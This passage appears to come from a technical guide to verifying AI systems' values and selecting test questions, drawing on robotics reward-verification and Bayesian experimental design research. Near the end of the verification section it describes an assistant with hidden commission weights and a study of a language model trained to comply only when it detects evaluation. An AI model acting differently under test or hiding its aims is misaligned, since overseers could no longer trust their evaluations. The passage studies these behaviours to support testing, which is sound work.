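The tester can calculate rewards from expected future rewards using the identity R(s) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], where Q(s, a) is the robot's expected total reward after taking action a in state s, and V(s′) is its expected total reward from the next state. Each reward therefore takes one query for Q and one for every possible next state. With two features and three possible next states, the tester needs eight queries, compared with one if the tester could read the weights directly.

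Preference tests require the least access to the robot's internals. They also check each row of Δ exactly, provided that the tester can find two paths whose feature counts differ by a positive multiple of that row. On the island, the remaining rows are the two route comparisons described earlier.

### Tests that only observe actions

A tester can often see only which action the robot takes. Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is then impossible in general, even for a rational robot. One reason is that the robot may take the correct action but value another one equally. The assistant with weights (1, 1), for example, might book the guest's preferred room in the test and the other one a day later. Another reason is that a robot chooses each action based on how it will act later, while the rows of Δ are calculated as if it will then follow the human's policy. Brown and colleagues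 compare three heuristics for choosing the states to test.

The simplest uses critical states, an idea from Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. A state is critical if the best action is much better than a random one:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − averageₐ Q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold. If four actions are worth 10, 9, 9 and 8, the gap is 1. If they are worth 10, 10, 10 and −40, it is 12.5, and the tester would want to know that the robot avoids the disaster. The method doesn't need linear features, so it also works with a learned estimate of Q. But critical states tend to repeat each other. On the island, almost every square on the shore may qualify, since a random step could land in the water, yet all of them test the same preference for land over water. A high threshold also hides small, persistent faults. A robot that loses one point at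 every step has lost ten in total at a discount factor of 0.9, and it may never make a mistake in a critical state.

Huang and colleagues instead computed the critical states from the robot's own Q and showed them to people deciding whether to trust it. In a study with 72 participants and the video game Pong, seeing the robot take a wrong action in a critical state sharply reduced trust, but leaving out a state that should have been critical had no significant effect on participants' reported trust. People may therefore not notice what a robot's own selection leaves out, which is a good reason to compute the states from the human's reward function, as Brown and colleagues do.

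*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) presents set cover optimal teaching (SCOT), an algorithm designed to find the fewest demonstrations that would teach a learner the right behaviour. SCOT computes the inequalities behind the human's best policy, removes the redundant ones, and generates whole paths that follow the policy from each starting state. It then repeatedly picks the path that demonstrates the most inequalities not yet covered, until it has covered them all. How much a path reveals can depend heavily on where it starts. In a grid of six squares, a path from one corner fully determined the human's policy, while another path left open the possibility that all squares were equally good. To use the chosen paths as a test, the tester places the robot in each state along them and compares its actions with the human's.

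Brown and Niekum compared SCOT with an older method that adds demonstrations until the volume of remaining reward functions stops shrinking. Over 20 random grids, SCOT used an average of 17.2 state–action pairs, compared with 8.5 for the older method at its most thorough setting. But learners taught with the older method's smaller sets chose a wrong action in 18.6% of states, compared with 0.7% for SCOT. This was partly because the older method can stop too early when actions tie. Once it has shown two equally good actions in one state, the remaining reward functions must lie on a flat surface, which has no volume, so it stops even though many different reward functions remain. SCOT took about a second to run, while the older method took nearly three hours.

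SCOT isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set. Brown and Niekum give it an approximation factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, but that is the usual guarantee for how much a greedy algorithm covers with a fixed number of choices. The usual guarantee for the number of choices needed to cover everything is weaker, and it gets worse as the number of inequalities grows. Brown and Niekum also assume that a learner won't settle on a constant reward function if a better explanation exists, which is true of standard learning algorithms but isn't something a tester can assume about a robot she didn't build.

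The third heuristic, ARP-bb (for "black box"), takes the rows of Δ that survive linear programming and tests the robot's action in the state each row came from. This usually gives the shortest test. It is also the easiest to pass by luck, because it may test each trade-off only once, and in some states a careless robot has a good chance of picking the right action. SCOT tests the same trade-offs more often, and some of that repetition helps catch a robot that isn't quite rational. None of the three should fail a rational robot that is exactly aligned, as long as the tester accepts any action tied for best, so the choice among them depends mostly on how many false passes she can tolerate in exchange for a shorter test.

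### When the human can't state the reward

Brown and colleagues also built tests for a simulated driving task in which the human has no written reward function and can only say which of two drives she prefers. Each answer gives a difference in features between the two drives, which becomes a row of Δ. The tester collects a set of preferences, removes the redundant ones and tests the robot on the rest. With a simulated human, one fully accurate test used only 6 of the 100 preferences collected.

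Accuracy was lower with real preferences. In a pilot study, Brown and colleagues, who knew the method well, supplied their own preferences, and the resulting tests were 72% accurate. A simulated human's reward function is built to fit the features, but a person may give inconsistent answers or care about something the features leave out. A single wrong preference can produce a question that aligned robots fail. A tester should expect the calculation to shorten her list of questions, not to correct her answers.

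Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, rebuilt the method from scratch in about two months and confirmed that it works in gridworlds. They also tried rewards that weren't linear in the features and gave the robots more actions to choose from. They found high accuracy and low rates of both kinds of error with few questions. The original gridworld results are therefore unlikely to be due to a coding mistake. The replication also suggests that the method can work when rewards are somewhat nonlinear, but it isn't evidence for or against the weaker result with human preferences.

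### Two environments that stand for all the others

Each matrix Δ applies to only one environment. The island robot that gave water −500 points instead of −50 passed the test in its own environment, but it might behave differently in another. Brown and colleagues' two-query proof covers every environment with the same states and reward function, even if the actions and their consequences differ.

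The proof relies on gambles, following Amin and Singh's earlier work. The tester rescales the human's rewards so that her worst state is worth 0 and her best is worth 1, which makes land on the island worth 0.49. The tester then builds two environments in which the robot can either stay on land or accept a gamble that sends it to the goal with probability p and into the water otherwise. An aligned robot should stay in the first environment, where p is 0.47, and gamble in the second, where p is 0.51. A robot that gets both right must value land between 0.47 and 0.51. The robot that gave water −500 points values land at about 0.91 on the same scale, so it stays put in both environments and fails.

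The tester sets up a gamble of this kind in every state, each with its own probability. The robot's full policy in the two environments reveals all its choices at once, so the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of states, although the number of choices does. With 1,000 states, the two queries contain 2,000 choices.

If every reward is within η of the human's on the rescaled range, the loss in any environment is at most 2η/(1 − γ). For η = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.4 out of a possible total of 10. But the robot has to understand the invented environments, plan perfectly in them and keep the same reward function there. The tester also has to be able to create any transition and know the human's reward in every state. A simulated robot may meet these conditions. For a physical robot, or a language model reading a description of a gamble, the theorem is mainly useful for the idea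 of checking a value from both sides.

### Asking for an explanation of the reward

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) proposes a different kind of query. Its method, REVEALE (reward verification and re-alignment using explanations), is for agents that have learned a reward function from ranked examples of behaviour. Such examples often contain features that always occur together. If every dog in the data is walking with a person, a self-driving car may learn to stop for people with dogs but not for a dog alone.

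The tester picks a situation from the data and requests an explanation of the car's reward for that situation. The explanation gives the reward and a number for each feature's influence on it. In a sample explanation from Mahmud and colleagues' *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), a pedestrian and a dog together have an influence of 0.5, and the dog has only 0.15. The tester can see that the dog's influence is too low without testing the car on a stray dog. If she rejects the explanation, the car generates another from a different reward function that also fits its data. She indicates which explanation is more accurate, and the car updates its reward and repeats the test.

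For a linear reward, the most informative explanation is the gradient, which measures how much the reward changes with each feature. Mahmud and colleagues prove that one correct gradient from the tester removes all ambiguity about the reward function, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the list of its weights. Saliency maps give only the size of each feature's influence, not its sign, so with five features they leave up to 32 possible reward functions.

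If the tester can only rank pairs of explanations, each ranking halves the set of possible rewards on average, so seven rankings should remove 99% of the ambiguity. This assumes that the explanations point in random directions, an assumption that Mahmud and colleagues say may not hold in practice. Their experiments used 64 rankings for linear rewards and 256 for non-linear ones.

The experiments tested the method in five small simulated domains. In the dog-walking domain, the best possible average reward was −2.00. Learning from ranked examples alone gave −4.19, and adding ranked gradient explanations raised it to −2.01. Adding saliency maps lowered it to −15.6, because the car learned that dogs mattered but not whether they were good or bad. For linear rewards, accuracy stopped improving after 128 examples, because the extra ones came from the same source and contained the same coincidences.

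Value alignment verification can't correct a faulty reward, as Mahmud and colleagues say. They also say it can't check a robot's performance in new situations, but a tester who has the robot's weights can calculate Δ for another environment and check the weights again, provided that the features still describe that environment. REVEALE's real advantage is that a human can inspect the reasons behind a reward without writing down the whole reward function. But it needs an agent with an explicit reward function from which a program can compute the explanations. Mahmud and colleagues hope to add explanations in natural language, but a language model's account of its own reasons is much weaker evidence than a gradient, as the mismatches between stated and fitted reasons in Freedman and Toni's experiment suggest.

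### The assumptions, and what is left for language models

The shorter test depends mainly on the assumption that the assistant is rational. The tester can skip the easy hotel choice only because a consistent maximiser that gets the bargain and quiet choices right must also get that one right. An assistant that follows a mixture of habits might not. The linear model that Freedman and Toni fitted to language models' choices predicted about four in five of them, which is good for such a simple model but too low for a tester to assume the answers to questions she hasn't asked. She can check the assumption by putting one or two redundant questions back. If an assistant passes the bargain and quiet choices but fails the easy one, no set of weights on those two features explains its answers, and the calculation doesn't apply to it.

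The assumption of shared features is more dangerous, because a robot can violate it and still answer every question correctly. Suppose the assistant also cares about commission, and both rooms in each test question pay the same commission. Commission then cancels out of every row, and an assistant with weights of 2 for savings, 5 for quiet and 100 for commission still passes. To catch it, the tester has to vary a feature the guest doesn't care about. She can ask the bargain question twice, once with the better room paying 5 points less commission and once with it paying 5 points more. An assistant with weights of 2 for savings and 5 for quiet passes both only if its weight on commission is between −0.2 and 0.2. This adds two questions for each extra feature, and it works only for features the tester has thought of.

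The test also doesn't allow for a robot that answers differently because it is being tested. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that if a system's behaviour can depend on signs that it is under evaluation, passing a finite behavioural test doesn't establish that it is aligned, because an aligned system and one that complies only during tests can produce exactly the same results. In the hotel example, the assistant would have one set of weights for tests and another for real guests, and every row of Δ would measure the test weights. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply fully when a prompt contained an explicit sign of evaluation. Its behaviour was less reliable when the sign was only implied. Because he trained the model to do this, the experiment shows that such a system is possible, but not how common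 it is. He stresses that behavioural tests are still informative about how a system acts under the tested conditions.

Finally, the test requires the human's reward function to stay fixed. If the guest's weights change from (1, 2) to (1, 4), she no longer wants the bargain, and the row for that choice becomes (−3, 1). The assistant with weights (2, 5), which passed before, now fails. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, concludes that simple objectives can't describe value alignment and that systems need regular monitoring throughout their lifetime. Because the test is calculated from the reward function, the tester can recompute the questions when that function changes.

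A tester working with a language model therefore loses the guarantee and can't claim that two questions, or six, are enough. She can still use the method to write and prune questions. If she lists candidate value functions in words, she can replace linear programming by checking, for each question, whether some unacceptable candidate would fail it but pass all the other questions. If none would, the question serves only as a consistency check. She can also place questions on both sides of the human's own trade-off, since an assistant that cares too little about quiet fails different questions from one that cares too much.

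She can make the standard stricter without making the test longer. The bargain and quiet choices allow any ratio of quiet to savings between 1 and 3. Replacing them with differences of (11, −5) and (−9, 5) narrows the range to 1.8–2.2. But the guest then has to choose between rooms she likes almost equally, where she is least sure of her preference and a language model's answer is most likely to change with the wording.

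## Selecting questions by expected information gain

A test derived from a known reward function can fail a system on a single answer, because its designer assumes the system never makes mistakes. Language models do make mistakes, so a tester needs a way to choose questions when any answer may be wrong. Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics for planning measurements, provides one. The tester assigns a probability to each candidate value function and picks the questions whose answers are expected to change those probabilities the most.

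### How much an answer should reveal

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by the information it provides on average. Applying his measure to a test suite takes two inputs. The prior, P(c), is the probability of each candidate c before the question. The answer model, P(a | Q, c), is the probability that a system with value function c gives answer a to question Q. Once the answer arrives, Bayes' rule combines them into a new probability for each candidate, the posterior:

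P(c | Q, a) = P(a | Q, c) P(c) / P(a | Q)

Here P(a | Q) is the probability of the answer averaged over all the candidates.

Statisticians measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p. It is zero for a certainty, 1 bit for two equally likely options and 2 bits for four. Expected information gain is the average fall in the entropy of the candidates, and the tester can calculate it without working out any posteriors:

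EIG(Q) = H(a | Q) − Σ_c P(c) H(a | Q, c)

The first term is her uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty she would still have, on average, if she knew which candidate was true. The difference is the part of her uncertainty that comes from not knowing which candidate is true.

Suppose the hotel assistant has one of four equally likely aims: serving the guest, earning commission, finishing in as few steps as possible or avoiding complaints. The tester has drafted three requests:

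- Noisy room: the first room on the list is noisy and pays a high commission, and a quiet room further down pays little.
- Risky upgrade: the best room for the guest is last on the list, pays little and carries a small risk of a complaint.
- Identical rooms: two rooms differ only in their numbers.

| Request | How the candidates answer | EIG without errors | EIG with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
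| Noisy room | Two book the quiet room, two the noisy one | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Risky upgrade | Only the guest-serving one books the best room | 0.81 bits | 0.41 bits |
| Identical rooms | All four pick at random | 0 | 0 |

If the candidates make no errors, each candidate's answer is certain, so the second term is zero and the gain is the entropy of the answer. For the risky upgrade, the answers have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, so the gain is 0.81 bits. If every candidate answers against its own aim 10% of the time, the probability that the assistant books the best room becomes 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, with an entropy of 0.88 bits. Each candidate's answer now has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and subtracting that leaves a gain of 0.41 bits.

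The choice between two identical rooms has 1 bit of uncertainty, the maximum for two options. Knowing the candidate would not make the answer any more predictable, so the two terms cancel and the expected information gain is zero. Uncertainty sampling, a common shortcut that picks the question with the least predictable answer, would rank this useless request as highly as the best one.

If every answer is correct, two questions identify the candidate, provided the first splits the candidates in half and the second splits each of those halves in half. If 10% of answers are wrong, four questions yield at most 2.1 bits, and the tester can never be completely certain. Asking about the noisy room again would add only 0.21 bits, even if errors in the two answers were independent, while a new request that splits the candidates into different pairs would add 0.53 bits. Repeating the question would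 add even less if its wording caused the first error and causes it again.

### Choosing one question at a time

The best plan would specify which question to ask after every possible series of answers. Finding that plan is computationally intractable in general, and *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) notes that even a close approximation is hard to find. Testers therefore use a greedy method. They ask the question with the highest expected gain, update the probabilities and choose again. If questions differ in cost, they divide the gain by the cost. A simulated office task that costs fifty times as much as a described choice has to be at least fifty times as informative to be chosen over it.

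A tester who wants to use the same suite for every system has to choose all the questions before seeing any answers. She can still choose greedily, each time adding the question that most increases the joint information of the set. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) proves that a greedy sequence captures at least 1 − ε of the information in the best sequence if it has ln(1/ε) times as many questions. This guarantees at least 63% of the information when the two sequences are the same length, and about 95% when the greedy one is three times as long. The proof relies on diminishing returns, where a question adds less information to a large set than to a small one.

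If the answers contain no errors, the greedy method becomes generalised binary search. The tester picks the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly, and the answer eliminates every candidate that predicted a different answer. When each question has two possible answers, the question with the most even split also has the highest expected information gain.

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extends diminishing returns to questions chosen in light of earlier answers. An objective is adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of a question never rises as answers accumulate. Generalised binary search has this property when the benefit is the total probability of the candidates eliminated, because a question can't eliminate a candidate that earlier answers have already eliminated. With a fixed number of questions, the greedy method then achieves at least 63%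 of the benefit of the best adaptive plan.

Golovin and Krause first claimed that the bound on how many questions it takes to identify the candidate grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Other researchers found an error, and the corrected proof gave a bound that grows with the square of that logarithm. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) restored the single logarithm, but with an extra factor of four. For n equally likely candidates, the greedy method needs on average at most 4(1 + ln(n − 1)) times as many questions as the best plan. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) notes that the factor of four isn't needed when the answers are statistically independent, but in a values test they aren't, because they all depend on the same value function.

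These bounds are too loose to help much with a small suite. For eight candidates, the limit is nearly 12 times the best possible number of questions, and for 1,000 it is about 32 times. It is more useful to simulate the greedy method and compare its average number of questions with the theoretical minimum, log₂ n. If it takes 3.2 questions on average to identify the right one of eight equally likely candidates, no plan could save more than 0.2 questions, since the minimum is 3.

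Adaptive submodularity also saves computing time. Since a question's expected benefit can't rise as answers come in, its last score is an upper limit on its current one. The tester doesn't need to rescore a question as long as its old score is below the best new one. This saving matters if she has thousands of draft questions and has to query a model to predict how each candidate would answer.

### Volume removal and its flaw

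Researchers developed many of these methods for reward learning in robotics. A person compares pairs of trajectories (paths a robot might take), and the robot has to learn how much weight she gives each feature of a trajectory.

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues introduced volume removal, which aims to eliminate as much as possible of the space of candidate weights with each answer. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) explains that the objective has diminishing returns, so the greedy method comes with a guarantee. For a question with possible answers a, the expected volume removed is

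1 − Σ_a P(a | Q)²

This score is highest when all the answers are equally likely, whatever the reason. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question offering two identical trajectories therefore gets the maximum score, although its answer reveals nothing. In the hotel example with 10% errors, the identical rooms and the noisy room both score 0.50, while the risky upgrade scores only 0.42. The guarantee is sound, but it applies to this score and not to how much the answers reveal.

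Volume removal had still worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation being hard, so that the search usually settles on a good question before it finds the highest-scoring one, which is useless. But the questions it finds may be nearly impossible to answer. For example, a robot that has only narrowed the user's preferred speed to between 0 and 10 metres per second may ask her to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

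Expected information gain avoids this, because the second term penalises questions that the person would answer almost at random. Identical trajectories score zero, the lowest possible value. In simulations of four tasks with 100 randomly drawn sets of weights, information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal. It was still faster when the simulated users could also answer "about equal", an option that stops identical trajectories from being the optimum. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that wrong answers fell most in the early questions, which are the only ones a short test includes.

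Bıyık and colleagues also tested both methods with people, 15 in two simulated tasks and 12 with a physical robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. The samples were small, but the results agree with the simulations and the mathematics.

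For a language model, the equivalent of an easy question is one it answers the same way each time. A request that would in theory divide the candidates evenly is a poor choice if the model's answer changes from run to run.

### Asking only what affects the verdict

Learning an agent's exact weights can waste questions. In the earlier test with savings and quiet, an assistant passed if its weight on quiet was between one and three times its weight on savings. A tester who is already sure the ratio is above three knows the assistant fails. If she chose questions by expected information gain about the weights, she would keep asking whether the ratio is 5 or 50.

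The same thing happens with a list of candidates. Suppose the guest-serving and complaint-avoiding assistants are acceptable and the other two aren't. The noisy-room request then settles the verdict by itself. A request that separated the guest-serving and commission-earning assistants from the other two would also provide 1 bit about the candidates, but it would leave the chance of a pass at one half.

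Golovin and colleagues call the task of finding the right group, such as acceptable or unacceptable, equivalence class determination. They show that generalised binary search can do very badly at it. Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates, only one of them acceptable, and 100 questions that each single out a different candidate. The question that singles out the acceptable candidate is enough to decide the verdict, but generalised binary search scores all 100 questions equally because it counts eliminated candidates, so it may use about 50 questions on average.

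An obvious repair is to measure the information about the verdict instead of the candidates. This works for the noisy-room request, but it can fail when questions are useful only in combination. Suppose the tester doesn't have that request and has only these three, all answered without error:

- Request A separates the guest-serving and commission-earning assistants from the other two.
- Request B separates the guest-serving and step-saving assistants from the other two.
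- The risky upgrade singles out the guest-serving assistant.

Neither A nor B alone provides any information about the verdict, but together they settle it. The risky upgrade provides 0.31 bits, so the greedy method starts there and needs 2.25 questions on average instead of two. Golovin and colleagues construct cases with n candidates in which the greedy method needs more questions than the best possible method, by a factor that grows like n/log n.

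Their own algorithm, EC², considers pairs of candidates that would get different verdicts. Here there are four such pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable assistant. An answer eliminates a pair if it rules out at least one member, and EC² picks the question expected to eliminate the most pairs, weighting each pair by the product of its members' probabilities. Request A eliminates three pairs whatever the answer, while the risky upgrade eliminates 2.5 on average, so EC² starts with A and finishes with B. This objective is adaptive submodular, so Al-Thani and colleagues' type of guarantee applies to it.

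Golovin and colleagues extend EC² to handle wrong answers by replacing each candidate with copies that include the possible errors. If a system will give exactly one wrong answer in a 20-question pool, the tester makes 20 copies of each candidate, each wrong on a different question, and puts each candidate's copies in one group. She can then identify the original candidate if every pair of candidates differs on at least three questions. With more general errors, even asking the full pool may not identify the candidate. The tester can then group the possible sets of answers by the verdict she would reach after asking every question, and stop once no remaining answer could change that verdict. Alternatively, she can accept a small probability of error, as *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) does.

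One of their experiments closely resembles a small values test. It tried to identify which of four economic theories best described how a person chooses between lotteries that could lose $10, pay nothing or pay $10. Under the simplest theory, people maximise their average payoff; under prospect theory, they give extra weight to losses. In simulations with noisy answers, uncertainty sampling, generalised binary search and a greedy decision-theoretic method all identified the right theory less often than random questions did. Information gain did better than random questions, and a fast approximation of EC² did better still. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did marginally better than the approximation. The researchers then gave 30 questions each to 11 people. The average-payoff theory best described seven of them, prospect theory two, and each of the other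 theories one.

For reward functions with continuous weights, sorting the candidates into groups is less natural. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal et al., 2024) instead lets the tester supply a function f(c, c′) that measures how alike two reward functions are for her purposes. The method picks the question after which two reward functions drawn at random from the posterior are expected to be most alike. The measure could be how often the two give the same answers, how similarly they rank a set of trajectories, or the EPIC distance with its sign reversed. The method then does not ask questions to tell apart reward functions that lead to the same behaviour. Expected information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of a candidate's posterior probability.

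This approach is especially useful when the test situations differ from those in deployment, because the tester can calculate f on the deployment situations. In one of Ellis and colleagues' experiments, the questions compared comments from a pet forum, and the learned reward was used to judge comments from a philosophy forum. In another, the questions showed one model of robot arm feeding a patient, and the reward was for a different model. Their method beat information gain in both experiments and in an artificial task with 15 features, and they report improvements of up to 85%. All the answers came from simulated users who followed the assumed answer model, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when that model is wrong. Ellis and colleagues also note that information gain has no known theoretical guarantee when each question depends on the earlier answers. Their own method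 has one only if f satisfies adaptive submodularity, which common choices of f don't.

### D-optimal design for linear rewards

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, there is a cheaper alternative to working with a whole posterior. The tester describes each question by z, the difference in features between its two options, and assumes the same kind of logistic model that Freedman and Toni fitted to language models. The probability of choosing the first option is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z·w)), where w is the list of weights. The questions in a suite then add up to an information matrix:

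M = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ

where z zᵀ is the table of products of every pair of entries in z. This extends to several weights the p(1 − p) that measures information on a single scale. A D-optimal design is the set of questions that gives M the largest determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. A G-optimal design instead minimises the uncertainty of the least certain prediction.

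With two features and two questions, the determinant is the product of the two p(1 − p) factors and the square of the area that the two z vectors span. The best pair therefore has large feature differences that point in different directions. In the savings-and-quiet test, the bargain choice had a difference of (3, −1), the quiet choice (−1, 1) and the easy choice (1, 1). If the tester knows nothing about the weights and sets them to zero, every p is 0.5 and the pairs differ only in area. The squared area is 16 for the bargain and easy choices and 4 for the bargain and quiet choices, so D-optimal design picks the bargain and easy choices.

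But that pair is wrong for the pass-or-fail test, which needed the quiet choice and could drop the easy one. The easy choice does help to estimate the weights of an assistant that answers noisily. If the tester uses the guest's own weights of 1 and 2, the answer to the easy choice becomes so predictable that the order narrowly reverses, with determinants of 0.155 for the bargain and quiet choices and 0.142 for the bargain and easy ones. D-optimal questions thus depend on a guess about the weights, and they are better for estimating weights than for deciding whether an assistant passes.

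Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make a related criticism. They want to learn which option a person prefers in every pair, which depends only on the sign of z·w. Suppose the interval of plausible values runs from 2 to 8 for one pair and from −0.5 to 1.5 for another. A method that targets wide intervals would ask about the first pair, whose interval is three times as wide, even though only the second pair's sign is uncertain. Zhao and Jun's greedy method scores a question by half the width of its interval minus the size of the estimate. The first pair scores 3 − 5 = −2 and the second scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the method picks the second.

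Zhao and Jun's method can need far fewer questions when only a few preferences are weak. In their example, each of d possible questions tests a separate feature, and all the preferences are strong except one of size ε. A greedy method based on G-optimal design spreads its questions almost evenly, so the number it needs grows like d/ε². Zhao and Jun's method stops asking about each strong preference once it is clear, so the number grows like d + 1/ε². For 20 features and ε = 0.1, these come to 2,000 and 120 questions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

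A pass-or-fail test has the same structure, because the tester needs to know which option the system would choose in each case. But Zhao and Jun's score will select many questions where the options are nearly tied, and a language model is most sensitive to wording on those questions. If the guest hardly cares which of two rooms she gets, a tester should leave that choice out instead of using questions to become certain about it.

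### Reward models for language models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Paying people to label pairs of responses is expensive, so several research groups have tried to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which pairs to ask about. In 2025, Das and colleagues proposed asking about the pair with the widest uncertainty interval. The same year, Kveton and colleagues adapted D-optimal design to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

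Zhao and Jun compared their method with these two approaches and three others on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. They fitted a linear reward to the internal representations of a small language model, adding 50 labels at a time and averaging over 50 runs. Their method predicted held-out preferences most accurately throughout. D-optimal design did well early but then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. When they used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight responses, their method again did best, but only slightly better than D-optimal design, and some differences were within the margin of error. D-optimal design's later stall may matter less than its good early results when the budget is only a few dozen questions.

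Elaborate selection isn't always worthwhile. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random pairs in online DPO, where a model repeatedly generates responses, receives preferences between them and trains on the result. Across four models with up to 7 billion parameters, active selection didn't consistently increase how often judges preferred the trained model, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When that model trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its average score on general benchmarks fell by about 10 to 12 points, with huge variation between runs, whereas the score hardly changed with active selection.

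The result isn't strong evidence against expected information gain. Oh and colleagues tested a single active method, which first picks the prompts with the most varied responses and then the pairs with the largest difference in reward according to the model. The model already has a clear preference on those pairs, so Zhao and Jun's method would mostly avoid them. Oh and colleagues also aimed to improve a model by training, which can benefit from almost any sensible pair.

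The pool of questions probably matters more than the method of choosing from it. Oh and colleagues suggest that random choice did well because the model's own fresh responses were already informative. A pool of test questions may contain far fewer informative ones, like the hundred hotel requests of which only five were revealing. A tester can check her pool by calculating the expected gain for a random sample of its questions. If the average is close to the maximum, selection isn't worth the effort.

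### When the prior or the answer model is wrong

The prior determines which question looks best. With four equally likely candidates, the noisy-room request has a higher expected information gain than the risky upgrade. If the tester instead gives the guest-serving assistant a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, the risky upgrade is expected to yield 0.88 bits and the noisy-room request 0.72, assuming no errors. Golovin and Krause describe robustness to incorrect priors as an open problem.

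A confident prior can also keep a developer from asking any questions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot should stop asking as soon as no question's information gain exceeds its cost. Suppose a developer is 97% sure that her assistant serves the guest and gives the other three candidates 1% each. With a 10% error rate, the best question provides only 0.07 bits. If she sets the cost of a question at 0.1 bits, she won't ask any, so she won't test for the 3% chance that she is releasing a misaligned system.

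Scoring questions one at a time by the expected loss from a wrong verdict can undervalue questions that are useful together. After a single bad answer, the developer would still be 78% sure that the assistant serves the guest. If a false pass and a false fail were equally bad, no single answer could change her verdict, so every question would appear worthless, although several together could change it.

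It is safer to use a flatter prior for choosing questions than for interpreting the answers. Golovin and Krause describe an adjustment that improves the guarantee for generalised binary search when some candidates are very unlikely. It raises any probability below 1/n² to 1/n², where n is the number of candidates, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With four candidates, the minimum before rescaling is 6.25%, and the expected information gain from the developer's best question would rise from 0.07 to 0.31 bits.

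Errors in the answer model are harder to notice. If the true error rate is 30% and the tester assumes 10%, a question that splits the candidates evenly provides 0.12 bits instead of 0.53, so she needs more than four times as many questions as she planned. She will also be overconfident, because three answers that all favour one candidate over another multiply the odds by 729 in her calculation when they should multiply them by about 13.

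Errors in the predicted answers do more harm when the tester selects questions from a large pool. If she predicts how a system with each candidate value function would answer 5,000 draft questions, some predictions will exaggerate the differences between candidates, and those questions will tend to score highest. She can check the top questions on systems whose aims she knows, for example by instructing a model to follow each value function in turn, and discard any that don't produce the predicted answers.

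Language models could supply the probabilities, but they need calibration. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models a series of biological results and asked how likely a hypothesis was after each one. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones about three-quarters of the time, but by a standard measure of accuracy their probabilities were no better than always answering 50%. The researchers then trained a smaller open model to give accurate probabilities and used it to choose experiments by expected information gain. It obtained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model. Nobody has shown the same for questions about values, but the formula is identical. A tester who asks a model how each candidate would answer should therefore compare its probabilities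 with observed answers before using them to rank questions.

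## Using adaptive tests that place a system on a scale

The methods so far need a list of candidate value functions, or at least a list of the features a value function could weigh. A tester who has neither may still have the answers that a hundred earlier systems gave to the same questions. She can use those answers to build a scale and then find where a new system falls on it. Educational testers have done this for decades. They fit a statistical model from item response theory to past answers, then give each new person a computerised adaptive test, which chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers.

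For the hotel assistant, the scale could measure how firmly it puts the guest before commission. A request with $5 of commission at stake is an easy item, because almost any assistant will book the better room, and a request with $200 at stake is a hard one. Each candidate value function is then a point on the scale.

### The response model and its calibration

Most of this research uses the two-parameter logistic model, in which the probability that a system passes an item is

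p = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's position, b is the item's difficulty and c is its discrimination. A system passes half the time when its position equals the difficulty, and discrimination determines how quickly the probability of passing changes around that point. A system one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time if c is 1 and 95% of the time if c is 3. The simpler Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination, and a three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of passing to account for lucky guesses.

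To calibrate a pool of items, the tester gives them to a group of systems and records every pass and fail. A fitting program then finds the system positions, item difficulties and item discriminations that make this record most probable. The answers determine only relative positions, so the program usually sets the average position to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A system at zero is therefore average for the calibration group, but its behaviour may not be acceptable. The tester has to set the pass mark using other information, for example by asking people to judge the behaviour of systems at several points on the scale.

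Calibration, like the medium-difficulty filter for agent benchmarks, can remove items that matter for safety. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) dropped every question that more than 95% of its systems answered correctly. This suits its benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge but not a values test.

### One test from start to finish

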